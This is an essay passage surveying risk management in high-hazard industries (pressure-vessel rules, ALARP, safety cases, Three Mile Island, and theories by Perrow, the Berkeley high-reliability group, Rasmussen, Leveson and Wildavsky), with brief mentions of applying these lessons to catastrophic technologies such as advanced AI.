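# Whether Risk Management Can Keep Pace with Catastrophic Technologies: The Evidence from High-Hazard Industries

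## What risk management regimes do and why they are the usual answer

A risk management regime is the set of rules, bodies and routines that firms and the state use to identify, limit, monitor and learn from a hazard. The most elaborate regimes are in high-hazard industries such as nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil and chemicals, where one accident can kill many people or do lasting damage. Lawmakers and researchers now borrow from these industries when they think about catastrophic technologies, whose worst accident or misuse could kill on a very large scale. These include nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and many researchers would add advanced artificial intelligence.

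Regimes mostly grew in layers, and a disaster usually came before each new layer:

- Bhopal, India, 1984: a pesticide plant released toxic gas that killed thousands of people, and in 1990 the US Congress ordered federal agencies to write accident-prevention rules for chemical plants.
- Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, 1979: part of a reactor core melted, and within the year American utilities founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).
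- Piper Alpha, North Sea, 1988: 167 men died on an oil platform, and from 1992 British law required every offshore operator to submit a written case for the safety of its installation.

Britain's chemical rules have a similar history, which Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, traces. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 people, and the new national safety regulator set up an expert committee on major hazards. The Seveso disaster in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive, which Britain put into law in 1984. Bhopal prompted an amendment in 1987, and a warehouse fire in Switzerland prompted another in 1988. There are exceptions: the review behind Britain's general workplace safety law of 1974 was a planned one, and no disaster had set it off. Regimes also spread by imitation. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the European Union wrote an offshore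 safety directive based on the British rules, according to HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020). (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, so here it is describing its own regime.)

### The working parts, in one steel tank

The owner of a compressed air tank in a British factory has to comply with *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000*, which contain nearly every part of a risk management regime on a small scale.

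The work starts with finding the hazard, which in this case is stored energy. If a one-cubic-metre tank bursts at 10 bar above atmospheric pressure, the expanding air releases roughly 1.4 megajoules, about as much as a third of a kilogram of TNT. Stored energy also determines which equipment the rules cover. HSE's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)* explains that hydraulic systems are excluded because, although they run at high pressure, they do not store energy.

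Then the user must set safe operating limits, with a margin of safety built in, before anyone may run the tank.

Barriers come next. These are the equipment, procedures and checks meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident. They include the vessel's steel wall, a safety valve that opens when the pressure climbs too high, and a bursting disc, which is a thin plate that gives way before the vessel does. HSE's *Introduction to pressure equipment* lists the valve and the disc and tells owners to keep them correctly set and in working order. The operator's written instructions, including those for an emergency, are also barriers.

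Somebody also has to show that the arrangement is safe and will stay safe. For an air tank, this requires only the design information, the plate on the vessel and a document the law calls a written scheme of examination. A "competent person", in practice an engineer from an inspection firm or an independent part of the company, draws up or certifies the scheme before the tank goes into service. The scheme identifies the parts whose failure could hurt someone and sets out how and how often an examiner must check them.

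The examiner inspects the tank according to the scheme and signs a report, normally within 28 days. The report gives the condition of each part, the deadline for any repair and the date after which the tank may not operate without another examination. The owner and examiner can agree to postpone that date once, if the delay creates no danger and the owner tells the authorities beforehand. An in-house examiner should be independent of the people who run the plant and must have the authority to shut the equipment down.

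An examiner who sees imminent danger in a tank must tell its user at once and the enforcing authority within 14 days, and the tank must stay out of use until it is repaired. Employers must also report any vessel failure that could have killed someone, even if nobody was hurt. Such reports let a regulator learn from near misses.

The last part of a regime is enforcement. On 4 June 2013 a dye vessel at a carpet factory in Telford exploded and threw its quarter-tonne lid six metres into the roof. The vessel's regulator and pressure relief valve had both failed. The factory had a complete regime on paper, including a written scheme that covered the vessel, but the inspection firm had overlooked the factory's four dye vessels and nobody had completed the statutory examinations for three years. Magistrates fined the carpet company £10,000 and the inspection firm £13,000, according to HSM's trade-press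 report *Exploding vessel leads to prosecution*.

Fines can run much higher. In January 2026 a court fined the agrichemicals company Syngenta £400,000 over a release of high-pressure steam at Huddersfield in November 2023 (HSE, *Major chemical firm hit with £400,000 fine after dangerous steam release*, 2026). Corrosion was so widespread that fitters routinely cut through bolts instead of unscrewing them, and a corroded isolation valve gave way while a fitter was cutting. The company had relied on a single valve where official guidance recommended double isolation, and its risk assessment did not account for the corrosion. Syngenta reported the release itself and was sentenced more than two years later.

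### Rules that name the equipment and rules that name the result

Regulators can write the duties as prescriptions or as goals. Prescriptive regulation states which equipment or action the law requires. Wilkinson's example is a British rule of 1965 that required an appointed person to inspect and test every safety device on a power press after the tools were set and before anyone used it. Goal-setting regulation states the result and leaves the operator to show how to reach it. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, without listing the parts or describing the fence. Real rules mix the two. A tank must be "properly designed", which is a goal, and the examiner's report must arrive within 28 days, which is a prescription.

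Prescriptive rules are easy to check, but whoever writes them must already know the right answer, and that answer can go out of date. Many people credited the power-press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson, who was working on offshore safety for the Australian government when he wrote, doubts that anyone did the research to isolate the cause. He guesses that the rules would have done much less without active inspectors. Goal-setting leaves the firm to work out the right answer. That makes sense where the firm understands its plant better than any official could, but the outcome then depends heavily on whether the official can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

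The safety case is the most developed form of goal-setting regulation. It is a documented argument, with evidence, that an installation or system is acceptably safe for a given use. In the British version, the operator writes the case with the workforce's involvement. The case identifies the equipment and management arrangements that safety depends on and sets a performance standard for each. A regulator then examines it and can forbid the activity if the argument fails. Once the regulator accepts the case, the operator commits an offence if it runs the plant any other way, so it has in effect written its own prescriptive code.

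Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit of a safety case comes from writing it. While preparing its case, the operator of one 1970s platform discovered long stretches of pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. He also admits that the quality of a case often doesn't match the quality of the plant, since some well-run installations submit poor cases and some poor installations submit cases that make them look better than they are.

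In Britain, a risk is acceptable when it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may refuse the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Let C be the cost of a measure and B the money value of the harm it prevents. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis calls for the measure when C is less than B. ALARP calls for it unless C exceeds k × B, where k is greater than 1 and grows with the size of the risk. In its guidance, HSE gives no fixed value for k and says that there is no simple formula.

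Suppose, for illustration, that a £1 million shutdown system cuts the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 150 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the plant has 25 years to run. The system prevents an expected 0.34 deaths. At £2 million per death, the benefit is about £675,000. A firm using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would decline to install it. Under ALARP the firm would almost certainly have to pay, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. Now suppose both true chances are ten times smaller. The cost is then about fifteen times the benefit, and a refusal looks reasonable. The decision therefore depends on how often such explosions happen, which has to be calculated because nobody has observed it.

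In most cases inspectors avoid the arithmetic by comparing the plant with recognised good practice, which regulators, employers, unions and specialists have agreed through discussion. A new technology may have little or no relevant good practice, so HSE tells its staff to follow what exists and work from first principles for the rest. The method therefore has the least established practice to draw on when the technology is newest. HSE also acknowledges that ALARP does not mean zero risk, and that some harm will still occur unless the activity stops. A society can accept this when the harm is a burst tank, but much less easily when it is a pandemic.

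The engineering counterpart of these legal ideas is defence in depth, the use of several barriers so that no single failure causes an accident. It is appealing because the failure probabilities of independent barriers multiply. If three such barriers each fail once in a hundred demands, all three fail together once in a million. The weak point is the assumption that the barriers are independent. At Telford the regulator and the relief valve were separate devices, but the company had not properly maintained the vessel's safety devices and the examiner had not looked at them, so the same neglect may well have disabled both. Engineers call a single event that disables several barriers a common-cause failure.

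### The argument for management

People who answer a dangerous technology with more management rarely set out the whole argument. It needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology.
2. Designers cannot remove its hazard.
3. People can find out what the hazard is in time to act.
4. Organizations can keep the hazard under control, year after year.
5. Society can bear the cost.

If all five hold, management is the sensible answer. If one fails, something else starts to look better.

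The claim that somebody will build a dangerous technology is about history and incentives, and the evidence is the record of attempts to stop technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim in general form as the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, adds a reason this might hold even among well-meaning people. Suppose twenty laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging the release to be a good idea. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Sandberg and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

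Designers can engineer the hazard out of some technologies but not others. Sometimes the same property makes a technology both useful and hazardous. Compressed air is useful and dangerous because it stores energy, and a nuclear weapon could not serve its purpose without its destructive power.

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether people can know about a hazard in time: risk calculations checked against later events, near misses, and the dates when rules were introduced. The older literature is not encouraging. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Managing Technological Hazards* (1986), the geographer Robert Kates reported a survey showing that toxicologists had even minimal information on only a third of the drugs and pesticides in use and a fifth of the chemicals in commerce. He also estimated that hazardous surprises occurred about twice a year worldwide. The Three Mile Island accident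 surprised most scientists, although it fell within the range that some risk assessors had allowed for.

Steady control has attracted the most research. Theorists disagree about whether it is possible at all in complex systems, and the relevant evidence includes accident records, trials of inspection, before-and-after studies of new rules, and accident inquiries. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes an optimistic view. It credits the "dramatic safety gains" of industries such as nuclear power and aviation to institutionalized risk management, though it calls risk modelling only part of the explanation, and it urges AI developers to follow their example. It also calls for research into provably safe AI, because industries that build their technology from first principles can give guarantees that AI developers cannot yet offer.

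Cost studies test the last premise. Kates's group put the social cost of coping with technological hazards in the United States in 1979 at 7 to 12 percent of gross national product. About half of that was spent on management and the rest was damage, according to *Managing Technological Hazards*. Americans evidently bore this cost, but the main burden of managing a catastrophic technology may not be financial. Bostrom considered a world in which small groups could cheaply make weapons of mass destruction. He concluded that stabilizing it would take strong global governance and extremely effective preventive policing, with intensive surveillance of ordinary citizens. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but calls the remedy extreme and suspects that there are other solutions. He explores whether people could design surveillance that protects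 liberty, but leaves the design as an open problem.

### What more management displaces

The best-developed alternative is inherently safer design. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, made the case for it in the late 1970s, after Flixborough. A plant cannot leak what it does not contain, so he asked designers to hold less of the dangerous substance, replace it with a less hazardous one, run the process at less extreme temperatures and pressures, and simplify the plant so that there was less to get wrong. Bhopal became a standard example because the gas that escaped was an intermediate product that was convenient, but not necessary, to store in bulk. In the factory with the air tank, an engineer could replace the air-powered tools with electric ones. Without the tank, the factory would not need the safety valve, the written scheme or the examiner, and would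 not face the risk of all of them failing.

Kates liked processes that depend on "immutable laws of nature" instead of on people and machinery working correctly, and noted two reactor proposals of this kind. But he distrusted single fixes. American flood-control works had reduced the number of floods but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so total damage rose. Commercial aviation was his example of good practice because it combined many fixes, in aircraft and in crew training, at every stage between cause and accident. On this view, safer design reduces the work a risk management regime has to do but seldom replaces the regime.

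Redesign is cheapest before a plant is built, but disasters happen at plants that already exist. Sandberg cites a maxim from security engineering that security should be built in, not bolted on, because safety features added late often achieve little. ALARP can also work against redesign, since HSE accepts that bringing old plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable. This is fair to the owner, but it means that a hazardous design can stay in use after a better one is discovered.

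Limits on quantity or number are a cruder tool. British major-hazard law already sorts sites by how much dangerous material they hold. HSE's *Six-figure fine for ExxonMobil after five leaks of extremely flammable hydrocarbons* notes that the company's ethylene plant in Fife was in the upper tier because of the volume on site. Limits can also apply to how many laboratories may handle a pathogen or how many states may hold a weapon. Risk management sometimes reduces quantities without a limit. Wilkinson reports that some operators, while writing their safety reports, found they could cut their stocks of hazardous substances.

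Sandberg's survey of technology bans shows a mixed record. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely at the urging of its dairy industry. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. Other bans have been more successful. An international protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and states have shown little interest in them since. Human reproductive cloning stayed banned mostly because hardly anyone wanted it. No ban in the survey was completely effective, but Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when small groups can build the technology cheaply and secretly, when the rewards are large and when many parties have a say.

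These conditions also weaken the argument that a technology must be managed because it cannot be stopped. An inspector, too, needs something visible to inspect and an operator to hold responsible. A technology that is too small and scattered to ban is probably too small and scattered to license, examine and audit in the ordinary way. The argument works best for technologies that are too valuable to give up but still bulky enough to watch.

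The remaining alternative is to slow development. Funders and governments can do this selectively by delaying technologies that add risk and speeding up those that reduce it, an approach Bostrom named differential technological development. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption, where mathematicians and companies are building codes that can withstand quantum computers before anyone has one able to break the present codes. He thinks the order matters a great deal for powerful AI, which would probably be disastrous if it arrived before a method of making it safe. The approach requires people to know in advance which technologies are dangerous, and sometimes they cannot. Soviet censors saw no military value in a physicist's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber.

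### Three tests

A fair judgement of any regime, whether for air tanks or for pathogens, has to answer three questions.

To tell whether a risk management regime lowers harm, we have to compare the harm under it with what would have happened without it. A falling accident count is not enough to show that the regime worked, because accidents also fall when equipment improves, dangerous plants close or industries move abroad. A single disaster doesn't prove that the regime failed either, since some risk of disaster remains even when risks are kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For the rarest and worst accidents, there may be no count to compare.

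Risk management regimes require inspectors and paperwork, and they may restrict liberty. They can also deprive people of the benefits of a useful technology by delaying it or preventing it altogether. A regime should be compared with redesign, limits, prohibition and delay as well as with doing nothing, because it can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than another option.

A risk management regime needs to arrive soon enough. Regulatory lag is the time between a hazard's appearance, or its first disaster, and a working rule that controls it. Ten years passed between the Flixborough explosion and the British regulations of 1984 that made chemical manufacturers write safety reports. The chemical industry and its neighbours survived the wait, though there were further accidents. Writing rules in response to a first disaster can work for any hazard, provided most people survive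 that disaster.

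## Theories of whether complex hazards can be managed

The case for risk management depends on organizations being able to keep a hazard under control year after year. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, who based his case on the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, argued that organizations cannot do this with some technologies, however hard they try. Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organizations were already doing it.

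### Three Mile Island, valve by valve

The reactor had two loops of water. The primary loop was under enough pressure to stop its water boiling, and it carried heat from the core to a secondary loop, which made steam for the turbine. If the secondary water stopped flowing, the primary loop could not get rid of its heat.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a maintenance crew was using air and water to clear a blocked pipe beside the polishers, machines that remove dissolved minerals from the secondary water. Water had probably leaked through a faulty valve into the air lines that controlled the polishers' valves. Those valves shut, and the main feedwater pumps stopped. Water had got into the same air lines at least twice before.

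The designers had allowed for a loss of feedwater. Auxiliary pumps started automatically, but a closed valve on each of their two pipes kept the water from reaching the steam generators. The plant's licence prohibited running it with those valves closed. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that the pumps were running but missed the two lights that showed the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

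Meanwhile the pressure in the primary loop rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the accident found that the control-room light for this valve showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, but coolant was still pouring out through it.

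The operators might have recognized their mistake from the temperature of the pipe downstream of the relief valve. The pipe was hot, and the plant's procedures required operators to close a backup valve when the pipe passed 130°F (54°C). But the President's Commission found that the pipe had already been well above that temperature before the accident and that the operators had left the backup valve open, so they were used to a hot pipe.

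The most harmful reading was the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the primary loop. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, so they judged it from the pressurizer. As the pressure dropped, water in the core began to boil and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to fear a completely full pressurizer, which has no cushion of steam to absorb a surge. When the emergency injection pumps started automatically and began to replace the lost water, the operators therefore cut them back.

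The relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons (120 cubic metres) of coolant escaped, over a third of the total, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a history by the local watchdog group TMIA. The group says the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had closed the backup valve or left the injection pumps running. One shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

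### Perrow's argument

Two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, argued that one piece of equipment had failed and that the plant had the means to deal with it. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, thought people liked this explanation because a single fault can be repaired without giving up the system. He blamed the system itself, writing in a later book that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

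Perrow starts from the observation that parts and people fail in every system, even well-run ones. Some systems also have what he called interactive complexity, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. A stuck valve alone is a familiar problem, but the operators at Three Mile Island had never practised handling one together with a light that showed the command sent to the valve instead of the result, and a gauge that rose as the water drained away.

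The other property is tight coupling. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for people who work on patient safety, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain time once started. An office worker can put off dealing with a confusing file for a few days, but the operators at Three Mile Island could not put off dealing with the reactor, because a core keeps producing heat after it shuts down.

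In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the result a system accident, or a normal accident. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that "normal" means such accidents follow from the system's own characteristics. Perrow did not mean that they are frequent.

Perrow placed industries on a chart according to the two properties. The table gives some of his examples and the kind of control he thought each combination required.

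| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways: central control | Nuclear plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons, space missions: central control and local freedom together |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing: either will do | Universities, research firms, mining: local freedom |

He thought that systems in the top right-hand cell place conflicting demands on an organization. Because failures interact unpredictably, the people nearest the trouble need the freedom to investigate and improvise. But the parts are also tightly coupled, so improvising in one place can cause damage elsewhere, and a central authority has to dictate the response and drill people in it. *Book Review* concluded that these requirements "cannot be readily resolved", because an arrangement that suits one tends to damage the other.

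Perrow thought that adding safety devices, the usual remedy, could make a system more dangerous. Each new device can fail, and it can interact with every other part. Ten components can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Adding two safety devices raises those numbers to 66 and 220. Most of these combinations are harmless, but somebody has to find the ones that aren't. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

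Backups can also make people bolder. The managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 knew that the main rubber seal in a booster joint might fail. They trusted the second seal to hold, but both seals failed from the same cause.

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that people should abandon systems with extensive catastrophic potential, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. He did not want to ban every system that is both complex and tightly coupled.

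Three Mile Island is a weaker example than Perrow needed. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open on a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had also cut back the injection pumps. Little harm followed, because they found the open valve after about twenty minutes and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wanted the company to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The accident therefore looks more like a failure to pass on a known warning than an unforeseeable interaction. Perrow could answer that the industry produces thousands of warnings and that only the accident showed which one mattered. But that makes the problem one of sorting warnings, which better management might improve.

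### Organizations that seemed to be exceptions

The reply came from a group around Todd La Porte at Berkeley. Most accident researchers study accidents after they happen, but this group observed dangerous work on days when nothing went wrong. Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* describes this method as one of the group's lasting contributions. La Porte and Paula Consolini published the best-known statement of the group's position, "Working in Practice But Not in Theory", in 1991. The early studies covered two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, an electricity grid and firefighting teams, and related work included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

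On the carriers, researchers saw an arrangement that Perrow had thought close to impossible. The navy has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. At least three people controlled the setting of the cables that stop landing aircraft, and a senior officer supervised them. Anyone who noticed a problem was responsible for it until they had solved it or found somebody who could. Trial and error was too dangerous, so crews learned from stories, simulations and other people's accidents. At Diablo Canyon, researchers found that staff kept revising their written procedures because they assumed the procedures were incomplete.

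In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld generalized such observations into a list of five practices. People in a high reliability organization worry constantly about failure, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to the work in progress, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision. Hospitals and other industries have since borrowed the list.

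It is doubtful whether the list would work elsewhere. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who specializes in system safety, makes the most detailed criticism with Dulac and other colleagues in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They argue that the organizations in the studies had unusual advantages.

La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in the high-reliability organizations they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The technology was also stable. Air traffic control had hardly changed in thirty years, and aircraft carriers had absorbed only a few major innovations, such as jets and the angled deck, in about seventy-five years. Crews could therefore train constantly for conditions that would still exist the following year.

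The organizations also had money and few competing goals. In peacetime a carrier mainly trains, so its captain can cancel flying in bad weather, but a chemical company that kept halting production would lose customers. La Porte seems to have understood how demanding these conditions were, since he titled a 1996 paper "High Reliability Organizations: Unlikely, Demanding, and At Risk".

Leveson and her colleagues also deny that these systems were tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, divide the sky into sectors and limit the handovers between them, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. On an aircraft carrier, a sailor may stop a landing but may not order one, and stopping one is almost always safe over an empty sea. Abandoning a landing can be dangerous at a crowded airport, where pilots who broke off an approach have come too close to aircraft taking off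 on another runway. If Leveson and her colleagues are right, the Berkeley group had found well-run organizations in the safer cells of Perrow's chart and had not refuted him.

It is also hard to learn from the safest organizations because an observer cannot tell which of their habits make them safe. *Organizing for Reliability*, which the Berkeley researcher Karlene Roberts co-edited, describes a gun drill in which one soldier had no apparent purpose until a veteran of the First World War explained that the soldier's job had been to hold the horses. The book suggests that high reliability organizations probably also keep habits that have outlived their purpose. It also concedes that the original studies looked at subunits, such as flight operations on an aircraft carrier, which also has to handle weapons and feed six thousand people.

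High reliability theory predicts that an organization that adopts these practices will have fewer serious accidents than a similar one that does not. An organization that followed the practices faithfully and did no better would be evidence against the theory. But the theory becomes too hard to refute if its supporters define a high reliability organization by its safety record, because any organization that suffers a disaster then drops out of the category. Roberts proposed counting the times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and required a count in the tens of thousands for it to qualify as highly reliable. Almost any hazardous organization could pass that test if every second counted as an opportunity to fail. Accidents per unit of activity is the better measure, and on it aircraft carrier landings do fairly badly compared with many other risky activities.

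The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which the Berkeley group did not study, may be the most impressive case. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the navy created the programme to keep water out of its submarines and make sure they could surface if water got in. Leveson and her colleagues report that in the next 45 years the navy lost no submarine in the programme through hull failure. They call this astounding, but note that the goal was narrow and that the navy faced little commercial pressure.

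### Why safe work drifts

A company that adopts the right practices still has to keep them. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who spent decades studying industrial plants, asked what happens to working practices under ordinary daily pressure. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place in a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, and the workload becomes more than people will bear if it crosses the second. If it crosses the third, work is no longer done acceptably and control may be lost, perhaps irreversibly.

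People have considerable freedom within this space, and Rasmussen compared the small variations they constantly try to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers push work towards lower cost to avoid bankruptcy, and workers move towards less effort to avoid overload. Both pressures bring the work closer to the boundary of acceptable performance. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because each shortcut saves money or effort and most do no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA as the normalization of deviance.

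A safety campaign pushes in the opposite direction, but only for as long as it lasts. Rasmussen drew a diagram and gave no equation, but the reasoning can be written in one line. Let m be the margin between current practice and the boundary, e the pressure for efficiency, w the pull towards less work and c the push from the campaign, all in the same units:

change in m per month = c − (e + w)

If c equals e + w, the margin stays the same. When the campaign ends, the margin shrinks at the old rate, because the campaign did not change e or w. Rasmussen concluded that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end". A wider margin may not last either, because people adapt to it, as drivers do when they drive faster with better brakes. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it.

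Rasmussen's model also exposes a weakness in defence in depth. When a plant has several barriers, losing one has no immediate effect, so nobody may notice. Each department can then use up a little of the margin that the others rely on. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The immediate cause was that the crew had sailed with the bow doors open, but Rasmussen traced the accident much further back, through extra equipment that reduced the ship's stability, excess passengers, overloaded lorries, a transfer to a port with a different berth, and pressure to leave on time. People in different offices had made these decisions, and none of them could see how the decisions combined.

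Rasmussen's model predicts that barriers will decay faster where cost pressure is stronger, and that preventing one trigger will only delay the accident until another occurs. An inspector could test the first prediction by measuring the state of the barriers over several years in firms under different amounts of pressure. Decay unrelated to pressure would count against the model. Rasmussen's own evidence is weaker than such a test would provide, because he worked backwards from disasters, including Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, and so left out firms that faced the same pressure and stayed safe. Chernobyl also fits poorly with what he called an "aggressive, competitive environment", since a Soviet power station had production targets but no competitors.

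### Safety as a control problem

Leveson developed Rasmussen's idea that risk management is a form of control into an engineering method. She and her colleagues argue against both Perrow and the Berkeley group in two overlapping papers. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* appeared in the journal Organization Studies in 2009, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson) is dated 2011. MIT's copy of the 2011 paper has 2026 in its file name, but its front page is dated 2011 and its newest reference is from 2004, so the file name does not indicate a recent revision. Dulac, Marais and Leveson are harsher on high reliability research in this paper, and warn that some of that research's recommendations could even lead to accidents. The 2009 article divides its criticism more evenly between Perrow and the Berkeley group.

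Their main objection is that both camps confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, whereas a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which the engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. A second set of legs or a backup computer running the same software would not have helped.

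Leveson's alternative, which she calls STAMP, starts with constraints, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Each constraint is enforced by a hierarchy of controllers that runs from legislators through regulators and managers to operators and automatic controls. Orders and standards go down the hierarchy, and reports on what is actually happening come back up. Every controller also needs an accurate picture of what it controls. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed that the relief valve was closed when it was open, and their actions made sense for a plant with a closed valve.

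In 2000, contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The provincial government had earlier closed its water-testing laboratory. Private laboratories took over the work, but no rule required them to report contamination to the responsible ministries. Dulac and colleagues regard the loss of those reports as an important cause. Officials went on supervising the water without the information they needed to recognize that it was unsafe. A diagram of who reports to whom would have shown this gap before anyone fell ill, but a count of broken parts would have missed it.

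They also think Perrow gave up too soon because he considered only one remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also loosen the coupling or make the design safer, as Kletz recommended. This criticism is unfair to Perrow, who also recommended redesign. But they have a point about his chart, which gives each industry a single position even though two nuclear plants can differ greatly in how complex and how tightly coupled they are.

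The theorists disagree more deeply about delegation. Leveson and colleagues accept that an operator must sometimes break a bad procedure, but they point out that operators have also caused disasters by ignoring good ones, and that often only hindsight shows whether a procedure should have been followed. They therefore want people to work out safe responses for the system as a whole and train operators in them. In *The Safety Leadership Paradox*, Cowley and Denyer (2016) argue that an organization needs both discipline and skilled improvisation, and that failure to manage the tension between them is a major contributor to accidents. Perrow describes a similar conflict, but Cowley and Denyer expect leaders to be able to manage it.

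The weakness of the control view is that it defines an accident as the result of inadequate control, so every accident fits it. Leveson and her colleagues say that the use of their method, STAMP, on the space shuttle programme, missile defence and outpatient surgery shows that it is practical, but this is not evidence that it prevents accidents. In their simulation for NASA's planned return to the Moon, pressing engineers to work faster shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent and seriously harmed the safety of the design, because hurried work had to be redone. The finding is plausible, but it comes from their own model. A fair test would have one team analyse a design with STAMP and another with older methods, and then compare how well each had identified the accidents that later happened.

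### Wildavsky's case for resilience

All these theorists assume that people should try to prevent accidents. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky questioned how much prevention is wise. He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers after they appear and learning from them.

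People who rely on anticipation have to guess which dangers will arrive. Most of those they imagine never will, and money spent on them is not available for the ones that do. Precautions also carry risks of their own, as the zirconium in the Fermi reactor did. A rule that forbids any trial until somebody has proved it safe prevents people from discovering what is dangerous. Wildavsky therefore wanted societies to build up general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, which are useful against almost any danger. He still favoured anticipation where people could predict a danger well and knew how to prevent it.

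Resilience is appealing because it doesn't require predicting exactly how an accident will happen. A shipowner can provide lifeboats without knowing why a ship might sink. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held back most of the radioactive material, although nobody had foreseen that particular sequence of valve and gauge problems. But providing lifeboats also requires anticipation, because somebody has to expect that ships will sink and pay for the boats beforehand. The two strategies are therefore less separate in practice than in Wildavsky's argument.

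Wildavsky's theory predicts that where dangers are hard to foresee, people who experiment, recover and learn will end up safer than those who focus mainly on prevention. Cases in which early restrictions stopped a poorly understood danger with little sacrifice would count against it, as would a danger from which nobody could have recovered. Trial and error works only if the errors are small enough to survive, which is why the carrier crews used simulations. His advice is therefore best suited to the many moderate surprises in industry, and least suited to a pathogen that could spread around the world before anyone had learned anything.

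### Can anyone prove Perrow wrong?

Leveson and her colleagues tried to test Perrow's classification against accident records. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous cell of his classification, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing in the safest cell, but refineries and chemical plants have many accidents.

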